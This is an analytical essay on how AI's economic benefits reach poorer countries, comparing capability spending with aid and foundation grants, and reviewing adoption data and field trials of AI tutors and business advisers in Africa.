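Development aid is the largest pool of money for poorer countries, and it is shrinking. Preliminary figures from the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, show that its main group of donors gave $174.3 billion in aid in 2025. That was 23.1% less than in 2024 after adjusting for inflation and exchange rates, the largest annual fall on record. Germany became the biggest donor for the first time, giving $29.1 billion, about as much as Microsoft spent on finance leases.

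This total covers all aid, including food, vaccines and roads, and does not separate out AI. Aid for AI is surely far smaller. If it were 1% of the total, it would be about $1.7 billion.

The OpenAI Foundation is the largest charity in the United States by assets. Its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing obtained by the *New York Times* and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organisations that year. Nearly all its wealth is unrealised. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides the $167 billion into $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to more shares.

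Its grants have grown quickly since then. In March 2026 the chair of its board set a goal of investing at least $1 billion over the next year (Taylor, 2026, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). The goal included early spending towards a $25 billion commitment that the Foundation had made the previous October (Fortune, 2026). By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026, *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*).

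Not all of this is benefit sharing. The plan Taylor set out includes work on jobs, as well as research on Alzheimer's disease and open health data that could help people anywhere. It also includes biosecurity, independent tests of AI models and protections for children, which are mainly about safety. Some of the money stays in one rich country, the United States. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 nonprofits, based in 35 states and Washington, D.C., that will share $50 million to explore how AI can help the communities they serve. In September 2026 the foundation presented work on AI forecasts for smallholder farmers, which is closer to what the village without electricity might need.

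Money is only part of the effort, since a few good economists could design a tax or a treaty quite cheaply. The work, too, seems to be at an early stage. In August the OpenAI Foundation described its team as "still small" and was advertising more than 20 jobs, including a head of grant operations.

| | 2025 | 2026 | Main problem with the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | | | |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $416 billion (Platformonomics) or $359 billion (Axios) | $720–740 billion forecast (Fitzgerald) | Includes warehouses and computers that serve existing users |
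| Anthropic's May funding round | – | $65 billion (Anthropic) | Overlaps with the row above, and part is for safety |
| **Sharing** | | | |
| All development aid from the OECD's main donor group | $174.3 billion (OECD) | Not yet published | Only a small part can be for AI |
| UN Global Fund on AI | – | $3 billion sought (Guterres) | A target, not money in hand |
| OpenAI Foundation grants | About $41 million (Slashdot) | $1 billion approved in eight months, several hundred million paid (凤凰网) | Includes safety work and grants within the US |

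### How the ratios move

The UN's $3 billion and the $1 billion in grants that the OpenAI Foundation approved in 2026 can each look large or tiny, depending on the comparison.

| Compared with | UN target of $3 billion | Foundation approvals of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2026, $47 billion | 6.4% | 2.1% |
| Anthropic's May funding round, $65 billion | 4.6% | 1.5% |
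| OpenAI Foundation's assets, $167 billion | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| All development aid in 2025, $174.3 billion | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Microsoft's revenue in 2025, about $300 billion | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Four companies' capital spending in 2026, about $730 billion | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Guterres's comparison is fair for the largest companies but not for AI companies in general. Platformonomics reports that Microsoft's capital spending was 39% of its revenue in 2025, which implies revenue of about $300 billion. His $3 billion target is about 1% of that, but more than 6% of Anthropic's revenue. At their pace in the third quarter of 2026, the four big companies spend $3 billion on equipment and buildings in about 32 hours.

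The OpenAI Foundation's 2025 grants were about 0.025% of its assets, but this ratio is a poor measure of its generosity. The assets were valued at $167 billion on the last day of the year, about two months after the restructuring that created the Foundation in its present form. It began the year with about $14 million on hand and made grants of nearly three times that amount. Most of its wealth is also stock in a private company, which it can't readily spend.

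The 2026 figure is a better test, because by then the Foundation knew what it owned. American law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation isn't legally a private foundation, so the rule doesn't apply to it, but 5% of its $167 billion would be about $8.4 billion. It has approved $1 billion, well short of that, and even this took eight months.

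The Foundation's grants rose from about 0.01% of the four companies' capital spending in 2025 to about 0.14% in 2026, if approvals count as grants. But total aid from the OECD's donors fell from 86% of the companies' capital spending in 2024 to 42% in 2025.

By rough estimates, capability gets between about 13 and nearly 1,500 times as much money as sharing, depending on what is counted. The low estimate counts only a tenth of the 2026 capital spending, or $73 billion, as capability work. It compares this with $5.7 billion for sharing, made up of the UN fund as if donors had fully funded it, all of the Foundation's approvals, and 1% of development aid. The high estimate compares the whole $730 billion with half of the Foundation's approvals. The tenth and the 1% are guesses, and a full count would add other foundations and companies. But these would have to contribute another $67 billion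 a year to close even the smaller gap.

Capability almost certainly gets far more money than deliberate sharing does, but the ratio could be anywhere from about ten to more than a thousand. Any single precise ratio depends mostly on what one chooses to count.

### What a small share proves

People who try to direct charitable money to where it does the most good usually judge a problem by its importance, by how much progress extra work could make, and by its neglectedness, meaning how little money and work it receives relative to its importance. Neglectedness matters because work on a problem has diminishing returns. The first people to work on it can take the best opportunities, which leaves worse ones for those who come later.

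In a simple model, the good a field does grows with the logarithm of its spending, so each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good, *k*. If current spending is *x*, an extra dollar does good in proportion to *k/x*. On the generous estimate, capability gets 13 times as much money as sharing. An extra dollar would then do more good if spent on sharing than on capability, unless *k* were at least 13 times as large for capability.

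Sharing starts with an advantage in this model, but that doesn't prove the next dollar should go to it. Some important things cost little. A seat belt costs a tiny fraction of the price of a car, but that doesn't mean carmakers should spend as much on belts as on engines. Sharing might also do badly at first and improve with scale, contrary to what the logarithm implies, just as a power line brings a village no electricity when only half of it is built.

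Comparing the money with what remains to be done gives better evidence of neglect than any comparison with data centres, because the shortfall would exist even if technology companies spent nothing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh report that two billion people have no internet access and that one person in ten lives on the equivalent of less than $3 a day. If the UN raised its full $3 billion and spent it only on people who are offline, it would have a one-time $1.50 for each of them, which isn't enough for a phone or a connection. However, these figures are evidence that poor people lack infrastructure and income, and a donor could address both through projects unrelated to AI.

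### Whether capability work does the job anyway

Defenders of the present balance can reply that benefits can't be shared until capability work creates them. General improvements can also do more for access than a grant scheme would. Fitzgerald reports that Meta told investors it expected its Muse AI to become more than ten times as cost-efficient to run within a year. With a tenfold improvement, a consultation with the invented AI doctor would cost one cent instead of ten, and a clinic could see ten times as many patients for the same money.

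This is a good reason not to treat capability spending as harmful to sharing, but it isn't a reason to leave sharing unfunded, because each makes the other more useful. A better diagnostic model does nothing for the village until somebody installs the solar panel, and the panel is more useful once the model is good. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that markets have already spread some consumer AI very widely, but they doubt that markets will pay for infrastructure in poor places or design products for people businesses have historically ignored. They also quote a warning from the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that AI could reverse the gains developing countries have made from joining the world economy. In that case, more capability would leave some people worse off unless someone acted to prevent it.

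Nobody chose the ratio of 13 to one from a single budget. The investors who put $65 billion into Anthropic expected a return, and they wouldn't otherwise have given the money to rural clinics. The practical decision belongs to foundations, governments and company boards, which can move small sums in either direction. For most of them the reply is weak, because capability work easily finds other funders. A foundation that gave $10 million towards a data centre would change almost nothing, but the same sum could pay for many nurses and solar panels.

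Taxing AI companies to pay for sharing would mean giving up some AI progress. A tax of 1% on the four companies' 2026 capital spending would raise about $7.3 billion, more than twice the UN's target. If progress were proportional to spending, AI would lose less than four days of progress a year. This estimate is crude, and a tax could also discourage investment, but it suggests that sharing gets so little now that doubling it would barely slow AI down.

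### Whether safety comes first

Some people, including Karnofsky in Cold Takes, would put extra money into safety before sharing, because a catastrophe would leave nothing to share. His chief worry is misaligned AI, meaning systems that develop dangerous aims of their own and defeat humanity. He writes that if this happens, the other issues on his list "seem irrelevant". He thinks the risk is significant and underrated, and that people can do something about it.

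People must survive to benefit from AI, so the risk of catastrophe lowers the value of sharing those benefits, but only in proportion to its probability. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value, and take the value of a good future as one. A sharing programme that would make every surviving future better by a fraction *s* is worth (1 − *p*)*s*, and a safety programme that lowers the chance of catastrophe by *d* is worth *d*. If *p* is 10%, the risk reduces the value of sharing by only a tenth, and catastrophe would have to be close to certain to make sharing pointless.

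The real case for putting safety first is that *d* might be large per dollar. Cutting the chance of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth as much as making all surviving futures about 0.11% better. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today could think a good sharing programme would achieve that. But someone who gives great weight to future generations has to average *s* over the whole future. A few decades of better clinics would barely raise that average, unless the programme also changed something lasting, such as who owns AI or which institutions distribute its gains. Karnofsky is looking for problems where work could have that kind of lasting effect. So people who agree about the risk from AI can still disagree about priorities because they value the distant future differently.

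He also argues that it is very hard to say today what will be desirable in a radically different world. This is persuasive for some of his examples, such as which digital minds should have rights, but much less so for basic goods. It is difficult to imagine people ever regretting that a village got electricity and antibiotics ten years early.

Safety and sharing can also conflict directly. Karnofsky cites Nick Bostrom's worry that advances in do-it-yourself biology might one day let anybody with basic training kill millions of people. Giving everyone a powerful downloadable model could make such a disaster more likely. That is a good objection to sharing downloadable models, but not to sharing cash or a medical service that its provider can switch off.

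Most donors will fund both safety and benefit sharing. The OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for AI resilience, its term for work that includes model safety and biosecurity. Spending most of that on safety would be reasonable if good safety projects needed it. But a foundation that did so should not describe the whole sum as sharing AI's benefits, because the people in the village would be safer without being any richer.

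### Whether sharing can wait

The most practical reply is that AI companies should grow first and share later. If a foundation's investments grew by 20% a year, $1 billion today would become about $2.5 billion in five years. The foundation could then help more people, and it would know more about what AI can do. The biggest spenders also have little spare cash now. Over the year to September 2026, the four companies together had about $62 billion left after capital spending, 70% less than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. Setting aside an amount equal to 1% of their capital spending for sharing would use about 12% of that cash.

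But people who die in the next five years can't benefit from a larger grant in the sixth. Waiting is also risky for an organisation that keeps nearly all its wealth in one company. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, no higher than two months earlier, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections. The Foundation's stake may still have risen in value over the year, and the *New York Times* thought it almost certainly had. But a donor who waits because it expects 20% growth would have less to give if the stock halved instead.

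The OpenAI Foundation's early record also suggests that giving money away well takes practice. It had to hire programme heads, a finance chief and grant specialists before it could spend much, and months after approving grants it had paid out only part of the money. An organisation that waited for a trillion-dollar windfall before hiring anyone would probably waste a lot of it or leave it unspent for years. Countries need time too, because building a grid or training a generation of engineers takes years.

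A company or government can also commit now and pay later, which answers the complaint about cash. As Bostrom points out, a promise costs little while the profits are hypothetical, and they still are, because nobody knows who will win. If five companies are equally matched and one will eventually make a trillion dollars in profit, a promise today to give away 10% of that profit has an expected cost of $20 billion to each. Once the winner is known, the same promise would cost it $100 billion and the others nothing, so the one company whose agreement matters would have the most reason to refuse. Karnofsky suggests that rival countries might make similar deals, agreeing in advance to share resources and territory so that neither has to fear losing everything, but he says he doesn't know whether anyone could enforce them.

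He is also unsure that early action is easier for every policy. A safety net for people who lose their jobs to AI might be easier to pass once mass unemployment is real, because voters would see the need. That seems right for policies whose beneficiaries can vote. But a farmer in Malawi has no vote in the countries that can tax the winners, so she can't put much pressure on their governments. The case for early commitments is therefore strongest for sharing across borders.

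That is also where they are hardest to get. Two rivals who agree to share with each other both gain insurance against losing. The farmer's government has no leading AI company, so it has no chance of winning to offer in exchange, and a promise to the farmer is a gift. Uncertainty makes that gift cheaper for the giver, though not free, and it is getting more expensive. Investors value one developer at $965 billion, so its future profits are no longer very hypothetical, and its shareholders can estimate what a promise would cost them.

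## Data on who uses AI and who gains from it

Roughly a billion people now use AI, and about two-thirds of them seem to live in developing countries, though no treaty or global fund arranged this. If competition brings the benefits of AI to a farmer in Malawi anyway, she may not need a promise from an AI company.

### The market argument

The economist William Nordhaus calculated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators keep about 2.2% of the value their innovations create for society. Most of the rest goes to consumers through lower prices. This is the best-known estimate of how inventors and users divide the gains.

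Nordhaus's model starts with a firm that finds a cheaper way to make something. The firm keeps part of the saving as extra profit and passes on the rest through a lower price. As rivals copy the method, the extra profit shrinks. Nordhaus estimated these effects using data on productivity, prices and profits in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. Prices fell almost in step with costs, whereas profits should have risen with productivity if innovators had kept most of the gains. He concluded that innovators initially keep about 7% of the saving, and that this profit then shrinks by about 20% a year.

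If a saving lasts forever and the innovator at first keeps a share *α* of it, which erodes at a rate *λ*, the innovator's share of the total value is *α* × *r*/(*r* + *λ*), where *r* is the rate at which people discount the future. With Nordhaus's estimates of 0.07 for *α* and 0.20 for *λ*, and a discount rate of 9%, this comes to 0.07 × 0.09/0.29, or about 2.2%.

There are good reasons to expect AI to follow the same pattern. Serving one more user costs a company very little, so it can give away a basic version to attract customers. Rivals copy successful features quickly. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, notes that smaller models, models that anyone can download, and falling running costs make it easier to compete. An app needs no new wires or factories to reach people who already have a phone and a connection.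 Even people who never use AI can gain, for example if a seed company uses it to develop a hardier crop and competition keeps the price down.

Early evidence from the United States suggests that users get most of the value from generative AI. In 2025 the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that they had asked Americans how much someone would have to pay them to give up generative AI for a month. The average answer was $98, which comes to about $97 billion a year for 82 million users. The main AI companies' US revenue from generative AI in 2024 was about $7 billion before costs, or about 7% of the combined total. But answers to such questions depend on income. A nurse in Malawi might give up the same tool for $5 even if it did more good in her clinic than in an American office.

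AI companies may have more market power than the average American firm of the last century. If they initially kept 30% of the gains and lost only 5% of that profit a year, by the same formula they would end up with about 19% of the value, leaving about four-fifths for everyone else.

Nordhaus did not estimate how everyone else divides that remainder, though, and people generally gain from lower prices in proportion to what they buy. If all prices fall by a tenth, a household that spends $100,000 a year saves $10,000 and one that spends $1,000 saves $100. The innovators' 2.2% can also be a huge sum. If AI one day added $100 trillion a year to the world's income, their share would be $2.2 trillion, more than twelve times all development aid in 2025. Someone can therefore accept Nordhaus's estimate and still favour a windfall clause.

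### Who uses AI

Microsoft publishes the broadest international figures. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during each period, and compares the Global North (roughly the rich countries) with the Global South (roughly the developing ones). The figures up to early 2026 come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The Korea Herald published the second-quarter figures (Nam (2026), in *[Graphic News] S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption*).

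| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| North divided by South | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use between the North and the South is widening in percentage points. Microsoft reports that use in the North grew more than twice as fast by this measure in early 2026. Relative to its starting level, use grew by about 25% in both groups over the year, and slightly faster in the South in the latest quarter. The percentage-point gap normally grows for a while when a new technology spreads, even if later adopters are following the same path. At its current pace of about three points a year, the South would reach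 the North's present level in about four years.

A world average of 18.8% for AI use implies that about four-fifths of working-age people live in the South. Although they are less likely to use AI, they make up about two-thirds of its users.

AI use varies much more between individual countries than between the two groups. In the second quarter of 2026, 73.3% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI, as did 64.3% in Singapore and 40.6% in South Korea. In the first quarter, the rate was 31.3% in the United States and 23.1% in South Africa, the highest of any African country measured (Davison, 2026, *SA’s AI future is leaving millions behind*). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said at Davos in January that most of Africa is "below 10%" (GZERO Media, 2026).

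These numbers are least reliable where they matter most for benefit sharing. According to *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft calculates them by taking the share of Windows users who visit AI sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, multiplying it by a measure of how many people have a computer or tablet, and scaling up the result to include phones.

As a simplified example, suppose half the Windows users in a country visit AI sites, but only a fifth of working-age people have a computer. The method then estimates that 10% of working-age people use AI on a computer. If phones carry twice as much web traffic as computers there, it adds 20 percentage points for phone users and subtracts 2 for people who use AI on both, making 28%. Most of that total depends on the assumption that AI use is split between phones and computers in the same proportion as web traffic,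 which Misra and colleagues admit is hard to check.

They make other adjustments that pull unusual countries' estimates towards the middle. They blend a country's figure with the world average where few people let Microsoft collect their data, as in parts of Europe. They also set a minimum value for computer ownership, since the estimates for the poorest countries would otherwise look unrealistically low. Eight East African countries, including Ethiopia, Tanzania and Uganda, share one regional figure because they had too little data or too few people for separate estimates.

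The count also leaves out AI features inside other software, and coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026). Leaving out these features could matter a great deal if many people in poor countries use AI mainly through a messaging app. Microsoft's figures are therefore better evidence of the trend in a country with many computers than of the level of use in a country with few computers.

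Anthropic's Economic Index measures use of only one product, Claude. A country's score is its share of all Claude use divided by its share of the working-age population of the countries covered, so a score of 1 means that use is proportional to population. In September 2025 Anthropic gave Singapore a score of 4.6 and Canada 2.9, while Indonesia scored 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Per working-age person, Singapore used Claude 23 times as much as Nigeria.

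That gap is so large partly because the index measures the amount of use, so a programmer who works with Claude all day counts for much more than a student who asks it one question a week. Claude's users also aren't typical of AI users in general. The choice of measure matters too. India had low use per person, but it was among the five countries with the most total Claude use in a sample of a million conversations from November 2025, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide*.

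Both companies find that richer countries use more AI. Misra and colleagues ranked countries by income per person and by AI use, and found a correlation of 0.83 between the rankings, where 1 would mean an identical order. Anthropic found that a country with 1% more income per person has about 0.7% more Claude use per person. If that relationship held at all income levels, a country ten times as rich per person would use Claude about five times as much per person.

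Anthropic (2026) reported in January that Claude use was becoming more even across US states and, if the trend continued, would be equal per person in two to five years. Use across countries remained uneven. This suggests that markets can spread AI quickly where people already have electricity, internet connections and a common language, but that this spread may stall where they don't.

### Electricity, connections and languages

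The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications, estimated that 5.5 billion people were online in 2024 and about a third of humanity was not, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). The ITU's estimate of the number offline in 2025 was lower, at 2.2 billion people, or just over a quarter of humanity, but Guterres still used the one-third figure in his Shanghai speech in July 2026, according to Global Issues. Most people still offline are poor or live in the countryside, where connections cost more to build and bring in less revenue. In low-income countries, Misra and colleagues report, only 27% of people have reliable internet access.

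Microsoft's figures allow an estimate of how much of the gap in AI use comes from lack of internet access. In early 2026, 27.5% of people in the North used AI and 90.1% were online, so about 31% of those online used it. In the South, 15.4% used AI and 65.7% were online, which gives about 23%. If internet access in the South rose to the Northern level and the newcomers took up AI at the same rate as people already online there, AI use would reach about 21%, closing a little under half of the gap. The real effect would probably be smaller, because people who are still offline tend to be poorer and have less schooling.

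Lack of skills explains some of the rest of the gap. Microsoft estimates that 70.1% of people in the North and 48.2% in the South have basic digital skills. Among people with those skills, about 39% use AI in the North and 32% in the South. So a person with digital skills and a working connection in a developing country is about four-fifths as likely to use AI as a similar person in a rich one. The market argument is strong for people in that position but weak for the 11% of the South's population who have no electricity.

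Better language support also seems to increase AI use. In South Korea, use rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than earlier models. Scores on a common knowledge test in Japanese rose from about 50% to 80% between two earlier OpenAI models, and Japan has since become one of the fastest-growing countries for AI use. Microsoft treats both cases as signs that better language skills increase use. The timing fits, but companies were also improving and advertising AI in other ways during the same months, so language skills may explain only part of the growth.

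AI companies have a good commercial reason to improve their models' Korean and Japanese, since many speakers of those languages can pay. Chichewa, the most widely spoken language in Malawi, has more than ten million speakers, but they have far less money to spend. General improvements to models may eventually help with Chichewa too. Average scores have risen on one test Microsoft cites, which covers 14 languages other than English, including Swahili and Yoruba. But a company that prioritizes languages by their speakers' willingness to pay will usually get to Chichewa late.

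Price is an easier obstacle for markets to remove. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a free chatbot in January 2025, and within days it was the top-rated free app in Apple's American store. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* treats DeepSeek's growth in Africa as evidence that more people use AI when it is accessible. This is a success for competition, since no donor had to pay for it, but a free chatbot doesn't help people who can't charge their phones.

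The World Bank argues in *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* that developing countries have most to gain from "small AI", meaning cheap systems for particular tasks that people adapt to local needs and languages. Small AI would avoid the cost of building frontier models, but someone would still have to pay for the electricity, internet connections and skills it needs, which the World Bank identifies as barriers.

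### Where the computing power is

The data centres that run AI are far more unevenly distributed than its users. In May 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that, of the computing power in the large AI clusters it had identified, the United States had about three-quarters, China about 15%, and the rest of the world about 10%. These shares are rough, because many owners keep their facilities secret and Epoch's list probably covered less than a fifth of all such computing power.

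People can use AI without a data centre nearby. Norway has far less computing power than America, but 48.6% of its working-age people used AI in early 2026, compared with 31.3% in America. A clinic in Malawi can send a question to a server in Virginia if it has an internet connection and can afford the service.

The location of data centres matters more for profits, taxes and control. A country that rents all its computing power depends on foreign companies' prices and on their willingness to supply it. Marciniak adds that the same large companies can own cloud services, develop models, invest and compete with their own customers. They can reserve scarce chips for themselves and influence which new firms enter the market. Cheap downloadable models weaken that power but do not end it, because someone still has to provide the machines that run them.

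Hosting data centres isn't a clear benefit either. They used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, according to Marciniak, and the Irish regulator now requires new ones to provide generation or storage to match their demand. A poor country with frequent power cuts might do better to use its electricity for homes and workshops and rent AI from abroad.

### Speed compared with earlier technologies

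Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) calls AI the fastest-spreading technology in history, because more than 1.2 billion people had used it in less than three years. The World Wide Web took about 14 years from its public release in 1991 to reach a billion users, and mobile phones took more than 20 years from the first commercial networks to reach a billion subscriptions.

Electricity spread even more slowly. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, and about half of American homes had electricity by the mid-1920s. Around one person in nine in the Global South still lacks it.

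The comparison with earlier technologies favors AI, because chatbots reach people through networks and phones that others spent decades building and paying for. AI's first billion users were mostly the people who were easiest to reach, so their number is poor evidence of how quickly AI will reach the last two billion people, who still need electricity or phone coverage before they can use it.

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied how technologies spread over the past two centuries. They separated the delay before a technology reaches a country from how widely people there eventually use it. The delays in poor countries have become much shorter relative to those in rich ones, but the gap in eventual use has grown. In their model, these two changes account for about 80% of the divergence in income between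 rich and poor countries since 1820.

Comin and Mestieri's research is the best historical evidence against relying on AI's fast start to spread its benefits. ChatGPT reached most of the world within weeks. But if AI follows the pattern of earlier technologies, the important differences will appear later, in how many firms, clinics and schools reorganise their work around it. The large differences in Claude use per person could be an early sign of this. However, Comin and Mestieri mostly studied technologies that needed expensive equipment, such as railways and tractors, and each AI user needs less of it.

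### From use to gain

User counts don't measure how much people gain from AI. One person may use a chatbot to learn accounting and another to choose a pair of shoes, and each counts as one user. According to Nam, people in the Global South use AI more for learning and skills, while people in the North use it more for shopping, searches and feedback. The average user in a poor country might therefore gain more, or might gain less if she uses a weaker free version over a slow connection.

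People in richer countries use AI more, probably mostly because those countries already had good internet connections and many office jobs before AI arrived. To show that AI also makes countries richer, a study would have to follow similar countries over time and find that output grew faster where more people adopted AI. This would be hard to do now, because the first international estimates of use go back only to about 2024 and are least reliable for the poorest countries.

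A rough calculation suggests that the national effect of present AI use would be hard to see. If AI users do a tenth of their work with AI and get 15% more done in that time, output would rise by about 0.24% in the South, where 16.2% of people use it, and by about 0.43% in the North, where 28.8% do. The difference is smaller than the ordinary error in many countries' economic statistics. The figure of a tenth is a guess, and the effect would be much larger if AI began to do whole jobs.

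The 15% figure comes from one of the better workplace studies that Marciniak reviews. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues followed 5,172 customer-support agents and found that AI help raised the number of problems the agents solved per hour by 15% on average. New and less skilled agents improved most, while the best agents gained little speed and sometimes did slightly worse work. In an experiment with 453 professionals, ChatGPT cut the time they took on writing tasks by 40% and raised the quality of their work by 18%, again helping the weaker writers most.

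These results are encouraging for poorer countries, where trained specialists are scarce, if they hold there too. But the people in the writing experiment all had college degrees, and higher output doesn't guarantee higher pay. An employer whose agents solve 15% more problems can raise their wages, shorten their hours, dismiss some of them or take on more customers. Usage records don't capture these outcomes. Anthropic started a survey in April asking users about their work and opportunities, and acknowledged in June that it had previously lacked information about Claude's effects outside people's sessions (Anthropic, 2026).

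Marciniak cites research by Xiang Hui and colleagues, who found that freelancers in occupations highly exposed to AI got less work and earned less after ChatGPT and the main image generators came out. This was true even of freelancers with strong records. Their clients could get similar work for less money.

If AI halves the income of a translator in Nairobi from $10,000 to $5,000 a year and lowers the price of everything she buys by 10%, her standard of living falls by 44%, because her $5,000 buys what about $5,600 used to buy. An investor whose dividends stay at $10,000 a year is 11% better off after the same fall in prices. Prices fall for both, as the market argument predicts, but they would have to halve for the translator to break even.

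Nordhaus's 2.2% figure doesn't rule this out, because it measures the extra profits of innovators. A technology that replaces workers can also raise the income of people who own chips, land or data centres without having invented anything. In some economic models of automation, the poorest workers' wages stagnate even as total output grows. In the period Nordhaus studied, American workers mostly remained necessary, so competition that lowered prices didn't usually take away the wages people needed to pay them. If advanced AI can do most of what people now do for a living, the past half-century of American business is a much weaker guide to who will gain.

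AI use has spread to hundreds of millions of people in poor countries without much help. A commentary in Project Syndicate argues that AI's effects "will not naturally bend toward inclusion or equity" and that governments must change the incentives of its developers. That claim is too strong for AI use but more plausible for income, especially across borders. When a company in London replaces a translator in Kenya with software, the company and the software's maker split the saving, and Kenya may lose her income tax as well as her wages.

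## Field experiments with AI services and cash payments

Researchers can find out whether AI makes people better off by offering it to some people at random and comparing them with people who didn't get the offer. If the groups are large enough, they will start out much alike, so a later difference between them probably comes from the offer. Researchers can test cash payments in the same way. Most trials of AI services in poorer countries have been short and used models that are now old, but they measured what people gained, which researchers can't learn by counting users.

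### Chatbots as tutors

In June and July 2024, a World Bank team ran an after-school English course in nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve 90-minute sessions in which pairs of students, typically aged 15, shared a computer and practised with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Teachers supplied the opening prompts and kept the students on task. The Mastercard Foundation helped pay for the work.

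Of the students who wanted to join the course, 657 won places in a lottery and 671 had only their ordinary lessons. After six weeks, the students with places scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the schools' own exam, which covered the whole year's English. That result is more reassuring because the exam was not designed around the course.

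The trial had a serious dropout problem. Only 64% of the students with places and 50% of the others took the final test. De Simone and colleagues recalculated the effect under pessimistic assumptions about the missing students, and it stayed positive. But one school supplied a third of the sample, and without it the effect on the whole test, which also covered AI and computer skills, falls from 0.31 to 0.16. The course also gave students up to 18 extra hours of supervised study, so some of the gain may have come from the extra study time rather than the chatbot.

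A newer trial in Sierra Leone, Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), avoids that last difficulty. It covers 1,763 students in 48 maths classes at 12 junior secondary schools. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned half the classes to use Google's Gemini chatbot in about half their maths lessons for eight weeks. The chatbot sessions replaced ordinary lessons, and teachers in both groups had the same training. Students in the Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. Google has an interest in a good result, but it registered its analysis plan in advance and hired an outside firm to write and run the tests.

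In both countries, the students who were already doing well gained most. In Nigeria, students from better-off homes also gained more than poorer students, possibly because many poorer students had hardly used a computer before. Girls there seemed to gain more than boys, but a single girls' school with low starting scores may explain much of the difference.

Neither trial tested whether the students remembered what they had learned months later. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, retested 211 American undergraduates after a week. The students had 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and a random half could use AI. On tests taken without AI, the students who had been given access scored 0.28 standard deviations higher immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later. The gains lasted for students who had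 asked the chatbot to explain things and faded for the few who had let it write the essay. But students chose how to use it, so the two kinds of user may have differed in other ways. The African courses had teachers and prompts that steered students towards explanations. Without that guidance, a free chatbot on a phone at home might do less good, or even harm.

### Business advice in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested a business adviser built on GPT-4 that people could consult through WhatsApp. The researchers used Facebook advertisements to recruit 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, such as poultry farms and fast-food stalls. The typical owner was 26 and had a college degree. The researchers sorted the owners by gender and past performance, then randomly gave some the adviser and the rest a standard business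 guide. Funders included the Weiss Fund, the Agency Fund, Harvard Business School and the business school at Berkeley.

On average, the adviser had no clear effect on revenue and profits (an estimated gain of 0.05 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16). But owners who had been in the bottom half before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the adviser than without it, while those in the top half did about 15% better. The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit, because the confidence interval for the top half just includes zero.

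The published version of Otis and colleagues' study, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, attributes the gap between stronger and weaker owners to which advice they followed. Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. The adviser typically offered three to five suggestions at a time, and the owner had to decide which suited the business. An owner who cuts prices on a chatbot's suggestion, for example, will lose money if few new customers come. The researchers had first thought that the weaker owners asked for help with harder problems.

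### How a useful tool can widen gaps

Suppose one owner makes a profit of $60 a month and another makes $300. If the adviser lowers the first owner's profit by 10% and raises the second's by 15%, they make $54 and $345. Their average profit rises by nearly 11%, from $180 to $199.50, even though the first owner makes less than before.

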